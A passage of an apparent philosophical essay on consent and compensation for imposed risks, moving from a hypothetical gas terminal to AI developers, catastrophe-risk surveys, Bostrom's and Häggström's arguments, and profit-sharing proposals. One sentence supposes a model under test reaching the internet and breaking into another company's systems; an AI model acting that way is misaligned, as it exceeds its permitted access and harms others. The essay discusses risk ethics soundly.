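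Nozick's discussion of people who cannot afford to compensate their victims suggests that B's neighbours could insist on this. He is reluctant to forbid every risk that the actor could not pay for, since a person with epilepsy might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone. If we ban such a person from driving to make ourselves safer, he thinks we should compensate them for the disadvantage. But if a manufacturer wants to use a dangerous process because it is more profitable, he thinks the neighbours may stop the manufacturer without replacing the lost profit. So D would have little reason to complain if his neighbours refused to let him open the terminal until he had paid them.

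Paying in advance also has drawbacks. After an ordinary accident, a court can at least look at the damage, but a payment in advance depends on an estimate of the danger, which experience may never correct. If D puts the chance of an explosion at 0.2 per cent when it is really 2 per cent, he will pay B 2 instead of 20. The terminal will most likely not explode in either case, so D will seem to have been right.

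Advance payment also cannot compensate everyone. Nozick remarks that children who die from other people's risks never get the benefit of imposing risks themselves, and paying their parents does not change that. Calabresi and Melamed raise a similar worry about later generations, who may inherit a ruined environment they cannot repair. They offer this as a reason to make some entitlements inalienable, so that people alive today could not sell them at any price. B can accept 60 for the danger to herself, but she has no obvious authority to accept it on behalf of people who will be born after the money is spent.

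## Can sharing the benefits turn an imposed risk into a transaction?

B comes home to find a cheque for 60 from D. Suppose this is what she would have got by bargaining, so she has no complaint about the price. D would also like to say that he and B have made a deal. If they have, her consent permits the danger, and on Ferguson's view it would have cancelled her complaint about a much smaller cheque too. But so far D has only sent B money, and she has not agreed to a deal.

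### What a deal requires

In an ordinary sale, one side makes an offer, the other can accept or refuse it, and each gives the other something. A customer who dislikes the price of a lamp can keep her money and leave the shop no worse off. Most of the ways D could share his profits with B lack at least one of these features.

| | D builds anyway and posts B a cheque | D builds anyway and pays B if she signs | D builds only if B signs |
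|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an offer? | No, D just sends money | Yes, money for a promise not to sue | Yes, money for permission |
| What can B refuse? | The money | The money | The money and the danger |
| What does B accept? | The money | The money and the loss of her claims | The money and the danger |
| What does B give D? | Nothing | Her promise | Her permission |

Suppose D offers B 25. If D will build whether or not she accepts, refusing takes her from +5 to −20 and saves D 25. If D will build only with her signature, refusing leaves her at 0 and he loses his profit, so he has to take her answer seriously. Unlike Paula, who could not refuse her lottery prize, B can refuse D's money, but the money is the part she would like to keep.

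B bears the risk whether or not she agrees to, so D cannot show that she gives him something just by pointing out that she bears it. If a man takes apples from her tree without asking and leaves coins on the gate, she has not sold him the apples, even though he has paid for them.

The coins still matter because, on Hansson's view, a fair share of the benefits can help to justify exposing someone to a risk even if she never agreed to it. D would then owe B a share whether or not she signed anything, much as he might owe her a safe valve. If he wants to say that she agreed, he needs a substitute for her agreement, such as what she would have said, the benefits she has taken, someone else's consent on her behalf, or what she says later.

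### What B would have said

D might argue that B would have agreed to 60 if asked. Ronald Dworkin made the best-known objection to such arguments in *The Original Position* (1973), where he wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He was criticising John Rawls, who defended two principles of justice on the grounds that rational people would choose them if they did not know their own talents and tastes.

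Dworkin imagines two people who discover during a hand of poker that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, and the other refuses because he knows he is going to win. He would probably have agreed to abandon such hands if asked before the game. But Dworkin thinks this is only a way of saying that it would be fair to abandon the hand. If the winning player could show that abandoning it was unfair, there would be no further argument for him to answer. Similarly, if D says B would have agreed to 60 because 60 is a fair price, his argument is only that 60 is fair.

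Sometimes there isn't even a good argument behind the imaginary agreement. A player desperate to join the game might have accepted any rule the others insisted on. Dworkin says the player can admit this and add that he is lucky nobody insisted. B would have accepted 21 if D had refused to pay more, since 21 is more than her expected loss. So if the fact that she would have agreed were enough to justify a payment, D could justify paying 21 as easily as 60.

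Dworkin also describes someone who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. A court should not make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Suppose B would have accepted 60 when everyone put the chance of an explosion at 2 per cent, but D's engineers then find that it is 8 per cent, which raises her expected loss to 80. If she had signed a contract, D could at least argue that she had accepted the risk of bad news. But she signed nothing, so he cannot hold her to a price she would have accepted under the old estimate.

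Dworkin allows that hypothetical consent matters when a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding. If the man would have agreed to a transfusion, that helps to justify giving him one, even if he later converts to a religion that forbids it. The man loses nothing by not being asked. D could say the same of B only if she would have accepted 60 at once and could not have got more. Even then, D could have asked B first, which the doctor could not do with an unconscious man.

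Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, gives hypothetical consent a larger role. He considers an argument that it never helps justify an action. On this argument, the doctor may give the transfusion because the patient would have agreed, and she would have agreed because she wants to live. It follows that the doctor may treat her because she wants to live, and that her hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification. Enoch accepts everything except the last step. Patients might agree because they fear death, love their families or want to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may go ahead in all these cases, the best explanation may be that they would all have agreed.

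Enoch then compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if awake, one because she is a Christian Scientist and the other because he is afraid of needles. He thinks the doctor may treat the patient who fears needles, but that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more problematic. Her faith is part of how she sees herself, and overriding it would stop her from living by her deepest commitments. The other patient may well want to be rid of his fear.

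Enoch calls this concern nonalienation and distinguishes it from sovereignty, which is about who has the last say. For example, his daughter sometimes refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. If he insists, the decision is his, even though salt has little to do with his deepest commitments. Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation, because working out what someone would have said can help us avoid acting against their commitments. But it cannot serve sovereignty, because it doesn't give them the last say. He suggests that Dworkin's remark about contracts is so plausible because contracts are mostly about sovereignty.

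D should care about both. B has no strong feelings about gas, but one of her neighbours has campaigned against it all his life and would refuse any sum. If D sends each of them 60, he seems to treat the campaigner worse, although he asked neither. He therefore has a reason to rehouse the campaigner first. B's complaint is about sovereignty. Enoch mentions Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. B can likewise say that she would have accepted 60 but that D had no right to assume it.

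### People who refuse because of the money

D may also be wrong about what people would have said. In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee tested the plausible assumption that anyone who would accept a danger for nothing would also accept it for money. Switzerland was looking for a place to store nuclear waste, and they asked people who lived near a possible site whether they would accept a repository in their community. They then asked the same people whether they would accept it if the government paid every resident.

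Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) describes two surveys in which support fell when residents were offered payment. In the first, of 305 residents, it fell from 50.8 per cent without payment to 24.6 per cent with it, so at least half of the supporters withdrew their support. In the second, of 206 residents, it fell from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent. The offers went as high as $8,700 a person, but the amount made no difference. When the researchers raised the offer for people who had turned it down, only one accepted.

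Frey and Oberholzer-Gee think the payment crowded out people's sense of civic duty. Someone may accept nuclear waste nearby because it has to go somewhere, but see an offer of money as an attempt to buy her vote. People may also have taken the payment as a sign of danger. Few respondents saw such a connection when asked, but people do not always know what has influenced them. It's also easy to be public-spirited in a survey, because answering doesn't commit anyone to living near the waste.

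A later randomised experiment on new power lines in Germany had a similar result. Offers to pay residents personally reduced support, while offers to pay their community made no difference. The researchers thought the money might have weakened people's willingness to help or alerted them to drawbacks they had not considered. The sense of duty that Frey and Oberholzer-Gee describe still seems common in Switzerland. gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* reports a more recent national poll in which 84 per cent agreed that it is only fair to store Swiss waste in Switzerland. But 24 per cent had no interest in the discussion unless the repository came to their own neighbourhood.

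D could offer safety studies to people who took the payment as a warning, but he can't appease people who found it insulting by paying more. In either case, he can't tell whether a resident would have agreed just by adding the money to her expected loss, as we did for B. A resident who would have refused to sell her permission may still want compensation once D has gone ahead without it. Similarly, the owner of the apple tree might refuse every offer for her apples and still expect the man who took them to pay.

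### Cashing the cheque

Suppose B cashes the cheque. D might say that she cannot both accept the terminal's benefits and keep complaining about it. The principle of fair play gives him some support. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that when people restrict their own freedom for a joint enterprise, those who benefit owe them similar restraint, and Rawls later developed the idea. On this principle, someone who enjoys a clean shared kitchen should take a turn at cleaning it, even if she never promised to.

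Nozick replies with a story about a neighbourhood that finds a public address system. The neighbours assign every adult one day to play records, read the news and tell amusing stories. You sometimes open your window to listen. After 138 days your turn comes, and you would rather do something else. Nozick thinks you don't have to take it. If you did, people could put you in their debt by throwing books into your house and asking for payment. According to Song (2012), the challenge for fair play is to explain how people can owe anything for goods they "do not ask for but cannot reject".

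Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, answers that people owe something only for benefits they accept, not for benefits they merely receive. A person accepts a benefit if she tries to get it and succeeds. If it would reach her anyway, she accepts it only if she takes it willingly, knowing where it comes from and what burdens come with it. In one example, a man refuses to help his neighbours dig a well, then secretly draws water from it at night. He has accepted a benefit, whereas someone who cannot help hearing the loudspeakers has not.

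Taking a cheque to the bank makes B look more like the man at the well than she would if D had paid the 25 straight into her account. But he would have gone without water if he had stayed at home, whereas she would have faced the same danger if she had torn up the cheque. Cashing it shows that she prefers 25 to nothing, but not that she would rather have both the 25 and the danger than neither.

The neighbours who dug the well also gave up their time for a shared purpose, so the man was taking advantage of their effort. D, by contrast, has not restrained himself for B's sake. If anyone can appeal to fair play here, it may be B, who bears a burden that benefits D and his customers. But she never joined an enterprise with them either, so the principle does not fit her very well.

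Klosko points out in *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits* that people receive public goods such as national defence whether or not they accept them, so refusing these goods has different implications from refusing goods that providers can withhold. He thinks people can be obliged to support public goods that everyone needs, even if they say they do not want them. If the terminal kept the region's hospitals warm in winter, B might have a duty to put up with it. But she would owe this duty to everyone who shares the burden of supplying the region, including people who put up with other terminals, and she would owe it before D sent her anything.

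### When someone else says yes

A million residents cannot each negotiate with D, but they can choose someone to negotiate for them or vote on D's offer. If B hires a lawyer to bargain with D and the lawyer accepts 60 on her instructions, she has agreed to 60. Her mayor also represents her in a sense, but he would still be her mayor if she had voted for his opponent or not voted at all.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 residents vote to accept 60 each. D now has a good claim to the consent of those 700. He could say that the other 300, who voted no, also agreed to abide by the result because they chose to live in a town that settles such questions by vote. John Locke thought that people tacitly consent to a government by living in its territory, a view that *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (Simmons 1979) rejects. David Hume objected that we might as well say a man consents to a captain's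 authority by staying on a ship, even if he was carried aboard asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea. B is in a similar position, able to leave only by selling a house next to a gas terminal.

The vote may still make it permissible for D to go ahead. Towns decide by vote where to put roads and sewage works, and people who lose such votes usually ought to put up with the result. But this duty comes from the town's authority over them, not from their consent, so they can still complain about the price. If the mayor settles for 21, the dissenters can say that D paid too little and that the mayor sold their permission too cheaply. Enoch makes the related point that a dictatorship whose policies matched all its subjects' deepest commitments would still be a dictatorship, because the subjects would have no say.

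The result also depends on who votes. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 voters live within range of an explosion, and D offers every voter 1. The 900 who live further away gain 1 each and face no danger, while the 100 end up at −19. If everyone votes for what benefits them, the offer wins by 900 votes to 100, and the 900 have in effect sold something that belonged to the 100. D pays 1,000 in total, while even bare compensation for the 100 would have cost him 2,000.

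Limiting the vote to people within range would solve this problem, but someone has to decide where the range ends. Residents of the next town may be in some danger, and they may live in another country. Switzerland has changed who decides on nuclear waste. Voters in the canton of Nidwalden rejected a proposed repository in 1995 and again in 2002, and parliament then removed the cantons' veto over such projects. A national majority now decides if enough citizens demand a referendum.

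Governments have tried to answer similar questions about companies that develop medicines from plants, animals and microbes collected in other countries. Under Article 5 of the *Nagoya Protocol on Access and Benefit-sharing*, a 2010 treaty under the Convention on Biological Diversity, the country that provides the material should get a fair share of the benefits, on terms both sides have agreed. Sharing the benefits is not enough by itself, because Article 6 also requires the country's prior informed consent, unless the country has waived this requirement. The two sides must put their terms in writing, and these may cover disputes, intellectual property, use by third parties and changes of intent. For example, a company that got permission to study a plant for its scent might have to go back to the country before developing the plant into a drug.

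Under the protocol, a government cannot always grant access alone. According to the text on the Convention on Biological Diversity's website, countries should take measures to get the consent or approval of indigenous and local communities that have an "established" right to grant access. But countries have to do this only "in accordance with domestic law", so a government that has never recognised a community's right may be able to leave that community out. B would have the same problem if her state did not recognise her right to refuse D.

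The protocol's preamble, which the UK government's *Nagoya Protocol* (2025) reproduces, also calls for "an innovative solution" where it is impossible to get prior informed consent. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Text of the Nagoya Protocol* includes an article on a global benefit-sharing mechanism, which would support conservation worldwide but would not buy anyone's permission. D could similarly pay into a fund for the area's safety, sharing the benefits with people he cannot ask, including those who will be born near the terminal, without claiming that they had agreed.

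A country with a rare plant has one big advantage over B, because the company cannot make its product if the country withholds the plant. D needs nothing from B to run his terminal, so he has little reason to seek her consent unless the law requires it.

### Approval afterwards

Suppose the terminal closes after thirty uneventful years, and B tells D that she is glad it came. In law, a person can sometimes ratify an agreement that someone else made in her name without authority, which means she adopts it and it counts as hers from the start. If B's brother had impersonated her and signed a contract with D, she might ratify it once she knew the important facts.

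B's approval of the terminal is less useful to D, because it may depend on luck. If he had paid her only 1, she would be at +1 after thirty years without an accident, and might be content. The chance of no accident was 98 per cent, so he could expect her approval for almost any payment. If the terminal had exploded, she would have objected or would not be alive to approve. So her approval does not show that it was reasonable to expose her to the danger for 1.

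Dworkin's transfusion example supports the same conclusion. If the patient's later disapproval does not make the doctor's decision wrong, it is hard to see how B's later approval could make D's decision right. Enoch also doubts that later feelings settle the matter. He thinks it is more problematic to treat a Christian Scientist than to treat the patient who was afraid of needles, even if the Christian Scientist wakes up happy to have had the transfusion.

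B can still forgive D or give up her claim to compensation. If she tells him after ten years that she approves, and he would close the terminal if she didn't, she can also consent to the danger for the remaining twenty years. That would be an ordinary deal about the future, but it would not give him permission for the ten years when he didn't ask.

### Signing after the danger has arrived

D may want more than goodwill from the residents. Suppose the terminal is already running, some residents are talking about suing him, and he offers each resident a small share of his profits in return for a promise to drop any claims and stop protesting. If they accept, there is an exchange. But D had already put them in danger when he made the offer, and this changes which offers they will accept.

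| | D offers 5 before he builds | D offers 5 after he builds |
|---|---|---|
| B's position before the offer | 0 | −20 |
| B's position if she refuses | 0 | −20 |
| B's position if she accepts | −15 | −15 |
| The least B would accept | 20 | Almost nothing |

B would refuse the first offer and accept the second, though either would leave her at −15. If D had asked before building, he would have had to offer her at least 20 to get her agreement. By building first, he has cut the minimum she will accept to almost nothing.

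The table assumes that her right to sue is worth nothing to her. Suppose a lawsuit would cost her 10 and give her an even chance of winning 20. She would expect to break even, so she would still take 5 to drop it. D would also pay 10 for lawyers and have an even chance of losing 20, so the lawsuit would cost him 20 on average. Paying her 5 would therefore save him 15. If she shared one lawsuit with 99 neighbours, her part of the costs would be only 0.1 and her claim would be worth 9.9, so she would turn down the 5. D therefore has a good reason to approach the residents one at a time, before they talk to each other.

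Theories of exploitation that hardly applied to D while he ignored B now apply to him. The settlement is exploitative in Steiner's sense if endangering B was unjust. It also meets Vrousalis's condition if D uses his power over her to get her signature, for instance by telling her that the terminal will keep running whatever she does.

The non-worseness claim covers only people who were free not to deal, so it does not help D if he already owed B 20 for endangering her. He is then like a debtor who offers a quarter of what he owes in return for a receipt marked "paid in full". D may answer that he is treating B better than a developer who pays nothing, and she would rather have the 5 than nothing. But if a developer sent her 5 unconditionally, she could still claim the other 15, so the condition that makes D's offer look more like a deal also makes it worth less to her.

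Perhaps D thought the terminal was harmless when he built it, and his engineers discovered the danger in its third year. He did not mean to weaken B's position, and there may have been no injustice of the kind Steiner's theory requires. If D then hides the engineers' report and pays B 5 for her promise, her consent is invalid because he has misled her about what she is giving up. If he shows her the report, she knows what she is signing, but she would still be accepting 5 only because his terminal has put her at −20.

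On Wilkinson's account, B's consent may be invalid because D's wrongdoing narrowed her options, but that does not mean a court should stop her from signing. Wilkinson borrows an example from the philosopher Janet Radcliffe Richards in which kidnappers demand a ransom for a child. The parents' consent to paying is invalid, but it would be preposterous for the police to stop them for that reason. We call consent invalid to protect the person who gave it, and stopping the parents would only leave them with even fewer options.

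A court could instead let B take the 5 and refuse to hold her to her promise. But D won't pay for promises that no court will enforce, so some residents who would have got 5 will get nothing. It might be better to enforce only settlements of at least 20, or whatever the danger is worth. D could then still pay to end the dispute, but not at a price that B would accept only because D had already built.

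D could also restore B's power to refuse by shutting the terminal while they negotiated and keeping it shut unless she agreed. She would then be bargaining from 0 again and would have no reason to take 5. But this might ruin him, because B could demand almost as much as he would lose by closing, as the neighbours of the cement plant near Albany might have done. If he had made his offer before he built, B could have refused it at little cost to him.

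## How do these accounts judge AI developers and the people exposed?

D can identify who lives within range of a gas terminal by drawing a circle on a map. By contrast, a company that develops advanced AI may endanger everyone on Earth, including its customers, the writers whose books it has used and people who have never heard of it. These people's dealings with the company differ so much that it could exploit some of them and only endanger others.

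### How likely is a catastrophe?

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk were likely to do between late 2025 and late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy.

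The experts considered two scenarios. Under business as usual, governments and organisations add no further measures against AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the experts' average probability of a catastrophe for four of the 24 risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
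| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, and all 24 had at least a 5 per cent chance even with mitigations.

We cannot add these percentages together, because one disaster could fall under several headings and nobody asked the experts how likely at least one catastrophe was. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed no one would count as a catastrophe, although money could compensate for much of the loss. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a far stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, have produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. Smaller accidents are also possible, such as a setup mistake that lets a model under test reach the internet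 and break into another company's systems.

The experts rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable to these risks, and gave most of the responsibility for addressing them to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. Developers face lawsuits, damaged reputations and new regulations, but less of the direct harm. Their position is roughly D's, and the public's is roughly B's. The charge of exploitation depends on what developers owe the public, because D takes advantage of B by saving money on safety only if he owed her the protection. The experts' ratings suggest that well-informed people think AI developers owe the public protection, though a survey cannot establish a moral duty.

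Developers can hardly say that they were unaware of the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as putting the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent. On Ferguson's account, however, developers are exploiters only if they believe, or ought to believe, that their gains wrong somebody. A developer might know about the danger and sincerely think that the world is safer with a careful company in the lead. That belief would excuse the developer only if it were reasonable, and the developer has a strong financial motive for holding it.

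### The taxi and the drawbridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge ahead begins to rise. The driver asks whether to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes. You would say no, because there is a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

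Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5. The driver knows the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. Far more is at stake with AI, both good and bad. And the driver at least asks the passengers. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. His argument is least convincing on the stakes, because the driver's five minutes are worth almost nothing and a very useful product could do a great deal of good.

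Häggström discusses how much risk is tolerable using the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction that someone would accept in return for continued AI development. Aaronson's own figure is 2 per cent, because other things also threaten to wipe us out and AI might save us from them. Häggström gives no figure for himself but says his limit is far below the present risk, which he puts at more than 10 per cent. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

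He also warns against applying the limit to each model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent chance of extinction, humanity would have a slightly less than even chance of surviving 35 releases, even if each company had stayed within the limit.

Like a reservation price, a Faust parameter gives the worst terms a person would accept. Aaronson can set only his own. If B's is 0.1 per cent, he would accept a project with a 1 per cent risk and she would not, and the average of their figures is a limit that neither of them chose. A developer who picks a tolerable level of risk for everyone is therefore guessing other people's limits, as D guesses B's price.

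Häggström rejects the model of informed consent that doctors use, because giving each person a veto would stop almost any large project. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he suggests that developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

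In the terminal case, the 900 residents who lived out of range could outvote the 100 in danger. A vote on the risk of AI catastrophe avoids this problem because human extinction would affect everyone, so the natural electorate is everyone. But no institution can hold such a vote. An American election would exclude most of the people in danger, even if its voters considered only AI. A one-off world referendum would lack the authority that a town has over residents who lose a vote. Such a referendum would still be much fairer than letting a few companies decide, but the people who voted no would not have consented.

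### Is advanced AI a good gamble?

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to draw attention to the danger of extinction, has recently argued for accepting a large risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that developing superintelligence is more like having dangerous surgery for a fatal disease than like playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. Superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

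His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if medicine could keep their risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent.

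Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97 per cent risk, and he says his calculations do not by themselves support any particular policy. His other models include the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. In one, which gives less weight to years in the distant future, the best plan is to wait 8.4 years if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. If the risk starts at 5 per cent and falls at the same rate, it is best to launch as soon as possible.

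If this is right, the people exposed to AI risk may resemble B when D pays her 60, because they expect to gain overall. Ex ante, the developer has not harmed them, even if the danger is very large. But this defence works only for people who would receive the benefits. The table applies the formula to five people. The first two rows use Bostrom's assumptions about lifespans, and the other three vary them.

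| Years left without superintelligence | Years left if it succeeds | Risk below which she expects to live longer |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| 40 | 60 | 33% |
| 8 | 28 | 71% |
| 60 | 80 | 25% |
| 40 | 40, because the new medicine never reaches her | 0% |

The third and fourth rows show why age matters. An extra 20 years is worth a much bigger gamble to someone with 8 years left than to someone with 60. Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict in this way, and says that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. But a poor person has the most to gain only if she gets the treatment, and Bostrom leaves aside how the benefits might be divided between countries, or between the developers and everybody else. This simplification is reasonable in a model of the average person, but a developer who wants to justify endangering the woman in the last row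 has to consider how the benefits are divided, because any risk at all is a loss for her.

A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own preferences, as if a planner decided when to operate. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the odds can inform whoever has to choose. Häggström complains that the paper itself does not discuss consent.

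Bostrom's reply is a fair defence of his calculations, but it makes the comparison less useful to developers. A surgeon with an excellent record still has to ask a patient who is awake, and cannot operate just because the patient would live longer on average or would probably have said yes. Some patients would refuse. Häggström suspects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers this as a guess, but a developer who assumes that most people would accept such a risk is also guessing.

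The comparison also fails because there is only one operation for eight billion patients. An 85-year-old with heart disease may want it tomorrow, while her granddaughter would rather wait thirty years for it to become safer, so no launch date could suit everyone. If developers wait, the grandmother will die of a disease that they might have cured. Her complaint is serious, but it differs from her granddaughter's because waiting leaves her with an illness she already had, whereas launching exposes her granddaughter to a new danger.

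### Paying users

A subscriber who pays a company $20 a month for a chatbot has a contract with the company, so theories of unfair bargains apply to her directly. The company may exploit her in the ordinary way if it overcharges her because she cannot do her job without the chatbot. But her agreement to buy the service does not by itself mean that she has agreed to a catastrophic risk.

The subscriber has probably accepted some risks, such as wrong answers or lost files, because she can avoid them by not subscribing. But if she cancels, she loses the chatbot and still faces almost exactly the same risk of a catastrophe. If the company added a term saying that every subscriber accepts that risk, she would be like B when D offers her a cheque after he has decided to build, because refusing would not remove the danger. To accept the risk, she would also need some idea of how large it is, which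 even experts disagree about, and she could not accept it for her neighbours.

The company could answer that the subscriber has read the warnings and still helps pay for its research. This may give non-users a small complaint against her. Hartsock and Roark, who think consumers can exploit workers they never meet, might say that she benefits at the expense of everyone her subscription helps to endanger. But she can contribute to a danger without consenting to it, just as a driver who adds to her city's smog can still object to breathing it.

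Users would have stronger grounds for saying that the company uses them if it released models partly to find out how they fail. Häggström observes that people have kept finding new capabilities in leading models for many months after release. Suppose a company knows this and counts on the public to discover dangerous behaviour that its own tests would miss. It then needs the public as D needs the residents when he fits a cheap valve under an occupied street because they will smell a leak. Non-users caught up in a failure could be part of the experiment too. A company that tests as thoroughly as it can, and merely foresees that the public will find further faults, does not use people in this way.

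### People whose data or labour the company uses

Writers, artists and programmers have a stronger claim that AI companies use them. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the American public should own half of the big AI companies, and *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us* (Hale, 2026) takes its headline from his demand. Sanders was complaining about something the companies took. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that he argues AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so the wealth it creates must benefit humanity.

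The disappearance test supports the distinction between taking data and endangering people. A company would have no model if nobody had written the books, articles and programs used to train it. If everyone who is only exposed to the danger were out of its range, the company would still have the same model and roughly the same profit. The loss of one novelist would hardly affect the company, but the test is about everyone in her position.

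Using someone's work is not always unfair. A law student learns from other people's books and later earns money from what she learned, and nobody thinks she exploits the writers. The doctor who put people in a trance and made them work in his laboratory still seems to exploit them, even though he left them fully rested. So it may not be enough for a company to say that it left the novelist's books where they were, just as the driver in the fog takes nothing by using the taillights ahead. The novelist's case depends on whether she had a right to refuse or to ask for payment. If she did, she has some claim to a share of what the company earns, like the neighbour whose flour went into somebody else's cake without her permission. If she sells fewer novels because the model writes similar ones, she has also lost money.

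People paid to label data or rate a model's answers have a different complaint. They have agreed to a wage, so everything Ferguson and his critics say about underpaid workers applies to them. But like the subscriber's contract, their wage does not pay for the risk of a catastrophe, because they would face the same danger if they resigned.

A company may therefore exploit a novelist by using her books and also endanger her, but her complaint about the books would be just as strong if the model could never hurt anyone. A company that paid every author generously for a licence would have bought only the use of their work, not their consent to the risk.

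### People who use nothing and supply nothing

Suppose a retired farmer in Iowa and a retired farmer in Malawi have never used AI, and no company has used anything they made. The American will receive a yearly dividend from a public fund that owns shares in AI companies. The Malawian will receive nothing, and the new medicines will not reach his village in his lifetime.

Neither has made an exchange with an AI company, and no company needs either of them. A company might still profit from their weakness. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer that slows down to make its systems safer falls behind its competitors, while most of the benefit goes to society at large. A developer that does not slow down keeps its position because the farmers cannot make it slow down, much as D keeps 30 because B cannot make him buy safety equipment. If the developer owed the farmers more care, it takes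 advantage of them in Zwolinski's broad sense, though it does not use them in the narrower sense that Wood requires.

The developer may reply that if it slowed down, a less careful rival would take the lead and the farmers would be no safer. If so, its decision not to slow down may not harm them on a counterfactual test, which compares how they fare with how they would have fared otherwise. But every competing company can say the same about the others, and it would be strange if nobody were answerable for a danger they create together. The reply also doesn't show that the farmers agreed to the risk.

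The American farmer may expect to gain overall if the dividend and the other benefits are large enough. He can still complain that somebody else decided for him and, on Hansson's view, that his share is too small. The Malawian farmer has the same complaint about the decision, and he also bears the danger with no benefit to offset it. On Hansson's test, nobody may expose him to the risk unless he gains enough from other risks in the same system.

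| | Exchange | Use | Harm, judged ex ante | Third wrongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying users | Yes, for the service only | As customers, and perhaps as testers | Only if the danger outweighs their gains | No say about the danger |
| People whose data or labour the company uses | Paid workers, yes; many writers, no | Yes | Depends on pay, lost income and later gains | No say about the danger; perhaps use of their work without permission |
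| Non-users who would share the gains | No | No, but the company may profit from their weakness | Only if their share is too small to cover the danger | No say; perhaps an unfair share |
| Non-users who would not share the gains | No | No, but the company may profit from their weakness | Yes | No say and no share |

Many people belong to more than one row. A novelist who pays for a chatbot can complain about the price as a user, about the use of her books as an author, and about the danger as someone exposed to it. The people in the bottom row have the most serious complaint about the danger but are the hardest to describe as exploited, because the company has no dealings with them. Anyone who assumes exploitation is the only way to profit wrongly from other people will overlook them.

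### Proposals for sharing the gains

The Windfall Clause, an early proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2020), would have AI companies promise to give away part of their profits if those profits became enormous relative to world output. The promise would cost a company almost nothing to make while such profits seemed unlikely, and the money could help people in any country. But the company would pay only after it had succeeded, so people would receive nothing if a disaster came first.

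In 2026, politicians and companies discussed plans that could pay people sooner. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) includes a Public Wealth Fund among ideas that the company describes as "intentionally early and exploratory". According to The Decoder, the fund would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI by investing in AI companies and the wider economy. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* criticises the fund's mechanisms as vague. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports a more definite offer, under which OpenAI would donate 1 to 5 per cent of its shares to start such a fund.

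*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, describes a June 2026 bill that goes much further. It would take half the stock of the largest American AI companies through a one-off tax and put it in a fund worth about $7 trillion at current prices. An annual payout of 5 per cent would come to $350 billion, enough to give everyone in America about $1,000. An independent commission would use the fund's votes to block company decisions that it thought would hurt the public.

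| Proposal | Who receives it? | What do they receive? | When? | Before a disaster? | Could they refuse the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Potentially people in any country | Part of extremely large profits | After a company earns them | Only if the profits come first | No |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Every citizen, with the US as the main focus | A stake in a mixed fund | Undecided | Possibly | No |
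| Sanders's bill | Everyone in America | At first, more than $1,000 a year | Every year | Yes, for dividends already paid | Not individually, though a commission could block some decisions |

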